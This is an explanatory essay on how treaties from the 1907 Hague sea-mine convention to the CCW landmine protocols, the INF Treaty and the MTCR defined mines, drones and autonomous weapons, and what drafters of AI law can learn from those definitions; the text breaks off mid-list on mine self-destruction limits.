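# How arms control treaties defined autonomous weapons, and what AI law can learn from their definitions

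## How a legal definition decides which machines are covered

A pressure mine is an explosive charge with a fuze that responds to weight. A soldier lays it, arms it and leaves. After that, anything that presses hard enough on the fuze sets off the mine, whether it is an enemy patrol the next morning or a farmer ten years later. The mine could loosely be said to decide when to explode, though nobody would call it intelligent.

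Mines were the first machines that international law regulated because they act without an operator. States agreed rules for sea mines in 1907 and for landmines from 1980, and later treaties and negotiations took up cluster munitions and autonomous weapons. Each time, the drafters had to define which devices they meant. Legislators who write laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have the same task. Weapons negotiators have already made several of the choices these legislators face, sometimes with unintended results.

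### Victim activation

A weapon is victim-activated when the person or vehicle it harms sets it off. A command-detonated weapon goes off when an operator decides to fire it. The two may contain the same explosive, but the operator has a chance to see who is approaching and hold back, which the soldier who laid a pressure mine does not. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2023, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Anti-personnel mines the false promise of security through exceptionalism in war* (2025).

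The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) groups victim-activated mines with far more advanced machines. It calls them "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because they detect the presence, proximity or contact of a person or object and then explode without human intervention. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, also lists anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among weapons that operate autonomously once someone has activated them. It adds that autonomy does not require AI, because a fixed sequence of actions with set parameters is enough. People also sometimes call all weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention "victim-activated", according to the ICRC's statement to UN talks, *Autonomous weapons* (2021). In the ICRC's view, the problem these weapons share is that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the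 precise time and place of the strike.

Not every lawyer classes mines as autonomous weapons. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets by itself after someone has switched it on. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) pointed out that a mine might meet this definition if "select" means only "triggered", but not if it means selection among possible targets. They preferred to discuss only weapons that select among possible targets.

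The ICRC objects to using the word "decision" for anything a weapon does. However sophisticated the system, a person decides to launch it and carry out the attack, and that person is responsible for whether the attack was lawful. Saying that a mine "decides" is therefore only a figure of speech, meaning that its sensor has reached its threshold.

### The treaty framework for conventional weapons

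International humanitarian law (IHL) protects people during armed conflict and limits how the parties may fight. Two of its customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty, prohibit weapons without naming any particular one. The first prohibits indiscriminate weapons, and the second prohibits weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 consists of a framework treaty with general provisions and, currently, five protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon or hazard: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded or abandoned munitions left after a war. As UNODA explains, any party may propose another protocol. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and adding a new one requires the agreement of every party,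 according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The CCW now has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus, has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the convention. The group has a working description of these weapons, called a characterization, but no binding definition. The parties' review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

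Some weapons treaties ban a weapon, while others restrict how states use it. As amended in 1996, the CCW's mines protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Hand-laid mines must also either destroy and deactivate themselves or lie in a fenced, marked and monitored area. The ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2023) describes these conditions alongside the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which separately prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the same class of mine. A government may have to add a fence or a timer if its mine falls under a restriction, but it has to give up a mine that falls under a ban, so governments have more reason to dispute what a ban's definition covers.

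A weapon that neither kind of treaty covers is still subject to law. The ICRC stresses that the CCW does not lessen a state's duty not to use weapons that break the two customary rules, whether or not a protocol mentions them. But no specific treaty rule, with precise and checkable conditions, applies to the weapon.

### The six parts of a definition

A legal definition of a machine can have up to six parts: the object, what triggers it, the human's role, the target, a test of purpose or capability, and the exclusions. Few definitions contain all six, and omitting a part affects coverage as much as including it.

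The object is the kind of thing the rule covers. The amended mines protocol uses "a mine" in one place and, for booby traps, "any device", which is broad enough to include a rigged door or kettle. Autonomy is harder to define this way. A commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks argues that a drafter can describe a tank or a cluster munition as an object, whereas autonomy is a function that many different machines can have. It concludes that any attempt to define LAWS as a clearly bounded class of weapon is "a non-starter". Most proposals therefore keep the object vague ("weapon systems") and rely on the other parts of the definition to determine which machines are covered.

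Under the mines protocol, the same explosive charge can fall into different categories depending on what triggers it. It is an anti-personnel mine if a person's presence or contact sets it off, and a booby trap if it goes off unexpectedly when someone opens a door. If a soldier places it by hand and sets it off by remote control or with a timer, it belongs to a third category, "other devices". The duties differ by category. For instance, only anti-personnel mines must be detectable.

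Definitions describe the human's part by saying what a person does, or fails to do, between switching the machine on and the harm. Here the drafter has to cut a continuum. Anderson and colleagues describe several points along it:

- a robot that spots an enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire;
- a system that starts the attack itself unless an operator vetoes it;
- a system that fires by itself but asks for authorisation when it estimates that harm to civilians would pass a set level.

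The phrase "without human intervention" does not specify how much human involvement would exclude a weapon from the definition. For example, it is unclear whether an operator who could have vetoed an attack but did not has intervened. The ICRC resolves part of this ambiguity by specifying that a person's initial activation of the weapon does not count as intervention.

The target is what the machine acts upon. The Ottawa Convention bans mines meant for people but not mines meant for vehicles, and this distinction becomes awkward when a person can set off an anti-vehicle mine. The ICRC sees a general pattern in weapons law of protecting people more strictly than objects, and proposes extending it by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. It would also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, whatever their target, and restrict all others.

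An exclusion removes from a definition something that its general words would cover. The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war covers munitions that failed to explode or that an army left behind. Those words would include many old mines, so the protocol excludes weapons that the mines protocol already covers. Other clauses look like exclusions but only clarify the definition. The ICRC's statement that autonomous navigation does not by itself make a weapon autonomous removes nothing, because its definition concerned only the selection of targets and the application of force. A true exclusion exempts machines that otherwise meet the definition, and manufacturers can design products to qualify for the exemption.

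### Purpose tests and capability tests

A purpose test classifies a thing by what someone designed or intended it to do, while a capability test classifies it by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. The CCW's protocols mostly use purpose tests. An anti-personnel mine is one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence or contact of a person", incendiary weapons are those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people, and the ban on blinding lasers covers those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

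The adverbs narrow these definitions a good deal. A munition designed to produce smoke is not primarily designed to burn people, even if it does burn them. A laser that measures distances may be able to blind a soldier and still fall outside the ban. The laser protocol addresses that gap with a weaker rule that requires armies to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use any laser system.

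The protocol on undetectable fragments instead prohibits weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with such fragments, so coverage depends on what the weapon does to a body, not on what its designer intended. Even UNODA's own summary of the CCW mixes the two, describing the protocol once with the words "primary effect" and once as a rule on weapons "designed to injure" by such fragments, which would be a different test. An effect test is close to a capability test but narrower, since a weapon may be able to do something that is not its main effect.

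Definitions of autonomous weapons tend to focus on capability, but a single word can change which weapons they cover. The ICRC's paper of October 2025 defines them as weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention. Its shorter position paper of March 2026 describes them as weapons that "can select and engage" targets without further intervention (ICRC, 2026). The word "can" means the definition includes a weapon with an autonomous mode that its crew never switches on. Under the earlier wording, one could argue that a weapon qualifies only while it is running in that mode.

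A test based on purpose relies largely on evidence held by the manufacturer, who also writes the product description and can word it with the law in mind. Capability can often be established by examining the machine, but many things can cause harm that nobody designed them to cause, and a rule based on capability alone may cover all of them.

### Definitions that cover too much or too little

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, judges a legal definition against the rule's objective. The definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation to meet that objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the rule should cover. The standard illustration comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. An automobile falls within what Hart called the core of settled meaning.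 Bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes fall in a "penumbra" where it is unclear whether the word applies.

The American jurist Lon Fuller was not satisfied with this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked about a military truck in perfect working order that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out would not make the park quieter or pedestrians safer, so a rule that covers it is over-inclusive. The rule is also under-inclusive, but what it misses depends on its aim: a visitor with a loudspeaker if the aim is quiet, or a galloping horse if the aim is safety.

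*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that the bicycle and the truck pose different problems for a rule banning vehicles from a park. It is unclear whether the rule covers the bicycle, and a longer definition would settle that. The rule clearly covers the truck but produces a poor result, which could be fixed by adding an exclusion or by giving an official the power to depart from the text. Schauer also discusses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's point that even the most precise term can become vague when something unforeseen appears. Someone writing a park rule in 1958 could have listed bicycles and roller skates but could hardly have listed delivery robots.

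Existing definitions of AI are sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) examined one hundred official definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would treat a sundial as AI. Schuett points out that a law defining AI as a system that achieves its goals would leave out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that failure is what makes the car dangerous.

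### Who settles doubtful cases

Under most arms treaties, the states themselves decide what an unclear word covers. CCW parties meet every year, and since 2006 they have been able to convene meetings on compliance and draw on a pool of experts, but the convention has no court of its own. *Assessing the Interpretive Authority of States*, a chapter on treaty interpretation, observes that the parties' authority over the meaning of their own treaty long seemed obvious, but that changes in the international legal order have made the question more complicated. Judges at the International Criminal Court could one day have to rule on what the CCW term "specifically designed" means, because the court's statute makes it a war crime to use blinding lasers or weapons that injure by undetectable fragments. Otherwise, two governments can act on different readings of the same definition for decades.

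Under a statute, by contrast, a regulator usually decides first whether something is covered, in guidance or an enforcement decision, and a court has the final say. Schauer thinks Hart's park rule probably goes back to such a case, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1931 that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schuett notes that courts must eventually answer yes or no, however unclear the text. They can also rule against the text itself for being unclear. In the United States, a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning, and EU law requires that rules let those concerned know precisely what their obligations are. Treaty drafters face no comparable check, and they can leave a word's meaning open simply because the parties could not agree on it.

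## Sea mines in 1907 and unmanned missiles in 1987

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 regulates "automatic submarine contact mines" but does not define them, so readers have to work out from the phrase which mines it covers. The phrase leaves out mines that explode without contact, which navies acquired later. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and it included a definition of a cruise missile. That definition was broad enough for Russia to argue later that it covered American drones.

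### The rules of 1907

Russia and Japan laid thousands of mines around the ports of eastern Russia in their war of 1904–05, and the mines kept damaging merchant ships after the fighting ended. The dominant naval powers then wanted to ban mines, especially unanchored ones, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop of legal experts. Emerging naval powers objected because they relied on mines to hamper pursuers and enforce blockades. The 1907 convention is a compromise, and its preamble says that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid" mines altogether.

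Article 1, in the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, prohibits three things:

- laying unanchored automatic contact mines, unless their construction makes them harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them";
- laying anchored automatic contact mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
- using torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their mark.

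The one-hour limit lets a fleeing warship drop mines behind it and escape, and then makes the water safe again for merchant ships. The hour begins when the crew stops controlling the mine, which may be later than when the mine enters the water. On a literal reading, the hour does not begin while a crew is towing a floating mine on a line.

Two adjectives, "automatic" and "contact", determine which mines the convention covers. A commentary in War on the Rocks takes "automatic" to mean that a mine is not under the direct control of whoever laid it, so the convention does not cover command-detonated mines, which an observer on shore fires through a cable. "Contact" describes the trigger. The rule on torpedoes has no such adjective and concerns only what happens after a miss, so it applies to modern torpedoes that home in on engine noise as well as to the straight-running torpedoes of 1907.

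### Mines that explode without contact

A contact mine typically has horns on its casing and explodes when a hull strikes one. An influence mine uses sensors to measure a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure it causes, and explodes when the readings meet set conditions. Both are victim-activated, but an influence mine explodes without the ship touching it, so the word "contact" does not describe it.

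*Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) describes both contact mines and sensor-triggered mines in Iran's arsenal. The Maham-1 and Maham-3 both float on mooring cables, but the Maham-1 has contact horns, while the Maham-3 detects ships with acoustic sensors. Most versions of the Maham-1 carry 120 kg of explosive, the same as the Maham-3. A Maham-1 that broke its cable and stayed live would be a mine of the type that Article 1 prohibits, but a Maham-3 that did the same would not be, although it would be just as dangerous to a merchant crew. The Maham-2 lies on the seabed and reacts to sound or magnetism. It can wait several days before arming itself and can let a set number of ships pass before it fires.

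Lawyers disagree about whether the convention also covers influence mines. The War on the Rocks commentary holds that it does. Most automatic mines in 1907 were contact mines, so on this view the drafters were describing the automatic mines they knew rather than choosing one fuze over another. Haines (2014), in *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, argues that the convention is strictly relevant only to automatic contact mines. Haines points out that other kinds of mine already existed in 1907 and that the drafters left them out, which suggests that they chose the word "contact" deliberately.

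The text mostly supports Haines. The drafters repeated "automatic contact mines" in nearly every substantive rule, including the duty to take precautions for peaceful shipping. The exception is Article 5, which requires each party to do its utmost after a war to remove "the mines which they had laid". Those words, read alone, would include a magnetic mine.

The drafters expected to revise their work. They gave the convention an initial term of seven years and promised to reopen the question of contact mines six months before it expired. Given the date of the first ratifications, that meant the summer of 1916, when many of the parties were at war with one another. The peace conference meant to take up the matter never met, and the convention stayed in force, as it does unless a party denounces it. Germany laid magnetic mines in large numbers from 1939. Sweden later proposed a CCW protocol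 on naval mines but found little support, so the 1907 convention is still the only treaty on naval mines.

Britain had anticipated that someone might treat a gap in the convention as permission, so it signed with a declaration that the convention's failure to prohibit an act did not stop Britain from contesting the act's legality. The declaration did not fill the gap itself. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, lists it among the reservations.

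### The "sole object" of stopping merchant ships

Article 2 prohibits laying automatic contact mines off the enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". This purpose test is much weaker than the "primarily designed" test in the later CCW protocols, which can still apply when a mine has other, minor purposes. Under Article 2, a commander who wants to cut off an enemy's trade can avoid the prohibition by claiming that the mines are also meant for warships that might use the same port.

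Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, explains that mines may form part of a larger campaign such as a properly declared blockade. Because a blockade also stops merchant ships, a navy can lawfully achieve much of what Article 2 seems to forbid by laying mines as part of one. Even so, France and Germany both ratified the convention with a reservation to Article 2.

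### How later manuals restate the rules

States have not amended the convention, but lawyers have written restatements of the law around it. The best known is the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Italy first published in 1995. The manual is not itself binding. Its rules refer to "mines" without the qualifiers "automatic" or "contact", so they also cover magnetic and acoustic mines.

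The manual also changes the tests. Article 2 prohibits laying mines for one particular purpose, whereas the manual allows mines only for legitimate military purposes, such as denying an area of sea to the enemy. It adds a test of effect, under which mining must not have "the practical effect of preventing passage between neutral waters and international waters". A government cannot defend a violation of this test by claiming a different purpose. A test of capability requires a belligerent to give notice of armed mines unless they can detonate only against vessels that are military objectives, so mines with more selective sensors carry a lighter duty.

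The US Naval War College's Newport Manual is more cautious. Its editors set out to restate existing law rather than develop it, as the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) explains. According to Plotnikov's *International Law on Naval Mines* (2025), the manual distinguishes contact mines from influence mines but repeats the 1907 rules without settling whether they apply to both.

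Plotnikov also compared national military manuals. Britain's does not distinguish between contact and influence mines, and New Zealand's covers any mine "laid or released at sea". France's refers to automatic contact mines and does not explain whether the same limits apply to influence mines. Plotnikov found no state that denies that the rules reach beyond contact mines, and concludes that they can extend to every type. That is reasonable for the basic principles, since no navy may lay indiscriminate mines of any kind. But a manual that doesn't address influence mines is poor evidence that a government accepts a precise technical duty, such as fitting its acoustic mines with a device that disarms them when they break loose.

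### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

These questions became practical in 2026, when Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States and Israel. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated in June that about 80 mines lay in the usual shipping lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (2026).

By its own terms, the 1907 convention does not govern that war, because Article 7 limits it to wars in which all the belligerents are parties. The United States ratified it, but Iran signed in 1907 and never ratified, and Israel is not on the Dutch list. Haines found that the convention had never strictly applied in any war since 1907.

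Any duty on Iran must therefore come from customary law. The Just Security Q&A treats the convention's provisions as generally accepted custom. Plotnikov is less sure, and notes that the International Court of Justice has considered the convention at least twice without declaring it customary. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court based Albania's duty to warn ships of a minefield on "certain general and well-recognized principles" rather than on the convention. Even if the convention has become custom, it is still unsettled whether the custom, like the convention's text, is limited to "contact" mines. Haines, quoted by Plotnikov, thought the 1907 rules had become customary only for contact mines.

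Just Security's April 2026 analysis *Mined and Blockaded* accuses Iran of breaching the convention by failing to take precautions for shipping or give proper notice of the danger zones, and by losing track of its mines. As written, Article 3 imposes those duties only for anchored contact mines. The accusation therefore fits a Maham-1 well, but for a Maham-2 on the seabed it has to rest on the general principles, which leave more room for argument about what Iran should have done.

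Iran's apparent motive shows how little Article 2 would add. In July, the US Navy's top officer said Iran was mining the strait to push merchant ships into lanes near its shore, where it could control traffic and collect tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). If so, Iran was steering ships and charging them, which is arguably not "intercepting" them, and controlling the strait was at least one further object. The mines were also not off an enemy's coast, unless Oman counts as an enemy.

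The test of effect is harder to avoid. The Q&A experts accept that mines may channel neutral ships, but not that mines may in effect prevent those ships from passing through an international strait. The parties can still dispute which right of passage applies. Opinio Juris' *The Closure of the Strait of Hormuz by Iran* (2026) argues that the United States and Israel, which have not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, can invoke only a customary right of innocent passage, although Iran may not suspend that right.

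Iran has also used claims about mines that may not have exploded or may not exist. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that by November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were announcing almost daily that ships had hit mines, and that naval experts doubted these claims. The 1907 drafters required governments to warn of mines they had laid but did not address false warnings, which can also empty a shipping lane.

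The next gap may concern sea drones. Russia and Ukraine use remotely controlled explosive boats, which the second edition of the Newport Manual classifies as weapons, not warships. Plotnikov imagines a craft that waits at anchor near an enemy coast, programmed to attack any vessel resembling a warship. It would serve much the same purpose as a mine, and Plotnikov argues by analogy with Article 5 that the state that placed it should have to remove it after the war.

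### The INF Treaty and armed drones

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The drafters avoided the mistake of 1907 in one respect by not tying the definition to a particular engine or guidance system. The treaty defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift to stay in the air for most of the way (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). To count as a ground-launched cruise missile, it must also be "a weapon-delivery vehicle", which excludes unarmed reconnaissance drones.

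In the 2010s Russia argued that American armed drones met this definition. The argument is quite strong if the definition is read literally. The US Air Force's Reaper, a large armed drone, has nobody on board. It has an engine and wings, takes off from the ground, delivers missiles and bombs, and flies much farther than 500 km.

The United States replied that a drone is not a missile, because a missile destroys itself at the end of a one-way flight, while a drone returns, lands and flies again. It added that the treaty placed no limits on such aircraft. The difference is real, but the quoted definition does not require the vehicle to be expendable.

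The preceding paragraph of the treaty also supports Russia's argument. It defines a ballistic missile as "a missile that has a ballistic trajectory", whereas the definition of a cruise missile uses the word "vehicle". In START I, the 1991 treaty on longer-range nuclear weapons, the same two governments used a narrower definition. The text held by the Federation of American Scientists defines a cruise missile as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled weapon-delivery vehicle". An aircraft that lands after its mission would therefore have to qualify as a missile before the rest of the definition could apply to it.

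The American reading is still the better one for the INF Treaty as a whole. Treaty interpretation takes account of context and purpose as well as literal wording. The parties had undertaken to eliminate "missiles", and neither government in 1987 was trying to abolish reusable aircraft. Russia also had a reason to bring a countercharge, because the United States was accusing it of violating the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department found Russia in violation in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018. In 2016 the department specifically stated that a new Russian missile met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. Each side was therefore accusing the other under the same article, and no court had jurisdiction to decide between them. The treaty ended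 in 2019 after the United States withdrew.

### The missile regime's range and payload thresholds

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), also from 1987, is a voluntary arrangement among states that export missile technology and now has 35 members. Its purpose is to limit the spread of systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, "other than manned aircraft", as CSIS, a Washington think tank, quotes the regime.

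The strictest controls apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members review exports of these under a "strong presumption of denial". The 500 kg threshold roughly matches the weight of a crude nuclear warhead. Because the thresholds measure capability, a drone that carries only cameras still falls into Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

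The regime's definition covers drones deliberately, whereas the INF Treaty arguably covered them by accident. Its list names target drones and reconnaissance drones along with cruise missiles. Governments later began to want large drones for surveillance and for strikes with small conventional weapons, and aircraft such as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk became subject to a presumption meant for nuclear delivery systems. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the American response on the ground that many drones technically meet the definition but do not pose the threat of a nuclear delivery system. An obvious objection is that an aircraft able to carry a warhead can still carry one after it is sold, whatever use the buyer declared.

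In March 2018 the United States proposed relaxing the controls on slower drones, but the members did not agree on a change. In July 2020 it announced that it would apply a similar policy on its own, treating a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which carries no strong presumption of denial. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples of drones below that speed. The Commerce Department put the policy into its licensing rules in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

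In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration allowed more case-by-case review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. In September the State Department went further, announcing that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) compared this to how F-16s are treated and reported that it opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes the decision as a unilateral reinterpretation.

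The 2020 policy at least kept to the logic of the regime, since it added a speed limit to the existing limits on range and payload. The 2025 policy in effect treats drones as crewed aircraft, which the regime excludes. An F-16 can carry far more than 500 kg for far more than 300 km, and it is exempt only because its pilot sits inside it. A Reaper's pilot sits on the ground, and one can fairly argue that this difference should not matter much. But the State Department applied the policy to drones in general, and the same argument would not work for a drone that chose its own targets.

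### What "contact" and "unmanned" leave out and bring in

In the 1907 phrase, "contact" describes how a mine is triggered, and "automatic" means that no human controls it. Engineers later built magnetic mines, which explode without contact but are still dangerous because nobody checks what kind of ship is above them. They are also automatic, so the convention would have covered the influence mines of 1939, and most of those in use today, if the drafters had left out "contact". The EU's legislators risked a similar gap when they included a list of AI techniques in a draft definition of AI, but they later dropped the list.

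A rule about "contact" mines misses a magnetic mine that nobody is watching. "Unmanned" has the opposite defect, because it covers a Reaper whose crew can see the target and decide not to fire. In 1987 a long-range weapon with nobody on board usually flew to its target without further control, so the word was a fair substitute for "not under human control". It stopped being one once satellite links allowed a crew to fly an armed aircraft from another continent. The MTCR's numerical thresholds do not solve this problem, since they measure how much an aircraft can carry and how far, not who controls it. Numerical thresholds in AI laws similarly measure computing power rather than control.

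## The 1980 and 1996 UN protocols on landmines

The 1907 convention on sea mines covered "contact" mines, which left magnetic ones in doubt. Protocol II to the CCW, the first treaty on landmines, avoided that problem. Its text, published by the ICRC as *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980), defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode "by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". This covers fuses triggered by a tank's magnetism as well as those triggered by weight.

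The 1980 protocol did not distinguish mines meant for people from mines meant for vehicles. The ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998) recounts that humanitarian organisations documented very high numbers of civilian mine casualties from 1990, and that France asked for a review of the treaty in 1993. A review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, reached deadlock over mines and resumed in Geneva the following year. It produced the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. This protocol imposes its strictest technical rules on anti-personnel mines, so the drafters needed a definition to separate them from all other mines. The ICRC objected from the start to the word "primarily" in that definition.

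### The definitions of 1980 and 1996

| Term | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Munition on, under or near the ground, designed to explode by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle | Almost unchanged |
| Remotely delivered mine | Mine that arrives by artillery, rocket, mortar or similar means, or falls from an aircraft | Adds missiles; leaves out mines that a land-based system delivers from less than 500 metres |
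| Anti-personnel mine | No definition | Mine "primarily designed" to explode when a person is there, comes close or touches it, and that will injure, disable or kill someone |
| Booby trap | Device or material "designed, constructed or adapted" to kill or injure, which works unexpectedly when someone disturbs a harmless-looking object or does something that seems safe | Unchanged |
| Other devices | Hand-placed munitions that go off by remote control or after a set time | Adds manual firing and names improvised explosive devices |

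The definition of a booby trap is wider than that of a mine because it includes things that someone has "adapted", such as a hand grenade that a soldier ties to a tripwire. When the United States joined the amended protocol, it stated its understanding that a tripwired grenade is a booby trap and not a mine, as recorded in the UN's list of parties and declarations, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. On that reading, the grenade doesn't need a self-destruction mechanism or enough metal for detectors to find, though it is as dangerous as a mine to a person who walks into the wire.

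The protocols also forbid attaching booby traps to objects such as corpses, toys, food and medical supplies. Another rule forbids booby traps that look like harmless portable objects and are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". This rule omits the word "adapted". The United States recorded that the rule does not prevent soldiers from adapting other objects as booby traps, even in advance. On the American reading, a soldier may therefore fill an ordinary radio with explosive, although a factory may not produce exploding radios.

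Neither protocol defines an anti-vehicle mine. The category consists of all mines that are not anti-personnel mines. An anti-personnel mine must produce a detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron in a single mass, and it must destroy itself if it is laid outside a fenced and monitored area. Neither requirement applies to a hand-laid anti-vehicle mine, which is subject only to the general rules on matters such as indiscriminate use, recording and clearance. A government with a mine near the boundary between the two categories therefore has good reason to call it an anti-vehicle mine.

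### The dispute over "primarily"

Supporters of the word "primarily" were thinking of anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when an enemy soldier tampers with it. Because these mines are designed to be exploded by a person as well as by a vehicle, they might have counted as anti-personnel mines without a qualifying word.

Germany spoke at the closing meeting on 3 May 1996 for itself and nineteen other states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), they understood the word "primarily" to clarify that having an anti-handling device does not make an anti-vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine.

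The ICRC had opposed the word "primarily" for months. Its statement to the January session, *Review Conference of the States Parties to the 1980 Convention* (1996), argued that the definition of an anti-personnel mine should differ from that of a mine only in specifying a person as the intended victim. Otherwise, a munition that could serve both as an anti-personnel mine and for some other purpose might "escape all the restrictions". According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996), the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, called the word "a dangerous ambiguity" in April and predicted smaller, cheaper mines with both anti-personnel and anti-tank features. He proposed the same sentence without "primarily".

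Suppose a manufacturer designs a mine to explode under either a truck or a person on foot. It is an anti-personnel mine under the ICRC's wording, because it is designed to be set off by a person as well as by a truck. Under the adopted wording, somebody has to decide which purpose is the main one, largely from the manufacturer's own documents. According to the ICRC, manufacturers had developed several types of mine by 1998 that either a person or a vehicle could set off.

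Germany's statement answered much of this objection, because if "primarily" exempts only mines with anti-handling devices, the dual-purpose mine is still an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC's observer accepted this the same evening, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996), and said that the statement left "only one exception". The observer called this exception a serious problem when aircraft or artillery scattered the mines, because anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices would then endanger civilians as anti-personnel mines do, but would usually kill their victims. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, rejected the whole result and complained that governments had worked hard to "make room in the law" for anti-personnel mines.

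Germany's reading is not part of the treaty, and the states that repeated it when they joined did not all use the same words. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy and Sweden recorded versions of it with the United Nations, and Verdragenbank lists a similar statement from Austria. The Netherlands went further and declared that "primarily" means "only" this, which rules out any other use of the word. Switzerland's looser version excludes any mine designed to explode at a vehicle if the mine has an anti-handling device, so a maker could arguably exempt a dual-purpose mine by adding one. Pakistan instead used "primarily" to protect anti-tank mines that contain an anti-personnel mine as their fuse but do not explode when a person touches them.

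Most of the protocol's 107 parties recorded no statement about the word "primarily". Russia, China and the United States are among them. The United States had supported Germany's statement at the conference but left the point out of its nine formal understandings. Such statements are evidence of what a term means, but a state that never made one can still argue that "primarily" has its ordinary meaning of "mainly".

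The drafters wanted to protect one feature of one kind of mine, and they could have done so with an exclusion naming anti-handling devices, without weakening the definition for every other mine. An early draft of the Ottawa Convention kept the 1996 wording, according to the ICRC's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, but the negotiators removed "primarily" in 1997.

### How many mines may stay live

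The 1980 protocol allowed armies to scatter mines remotely if they could record the location accurately or if each mine had an "effective neutralizing mechanism", but it set no standard for how effective the mechanism had to be. Under the Technical Annex of 1996, no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, and no more than one mine in a thousand may still function after 120 days.

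For 10,000 activated mines the limits work out as follows:

- up to 10,000 may be live during the first 30 days;
- up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct by day 30;
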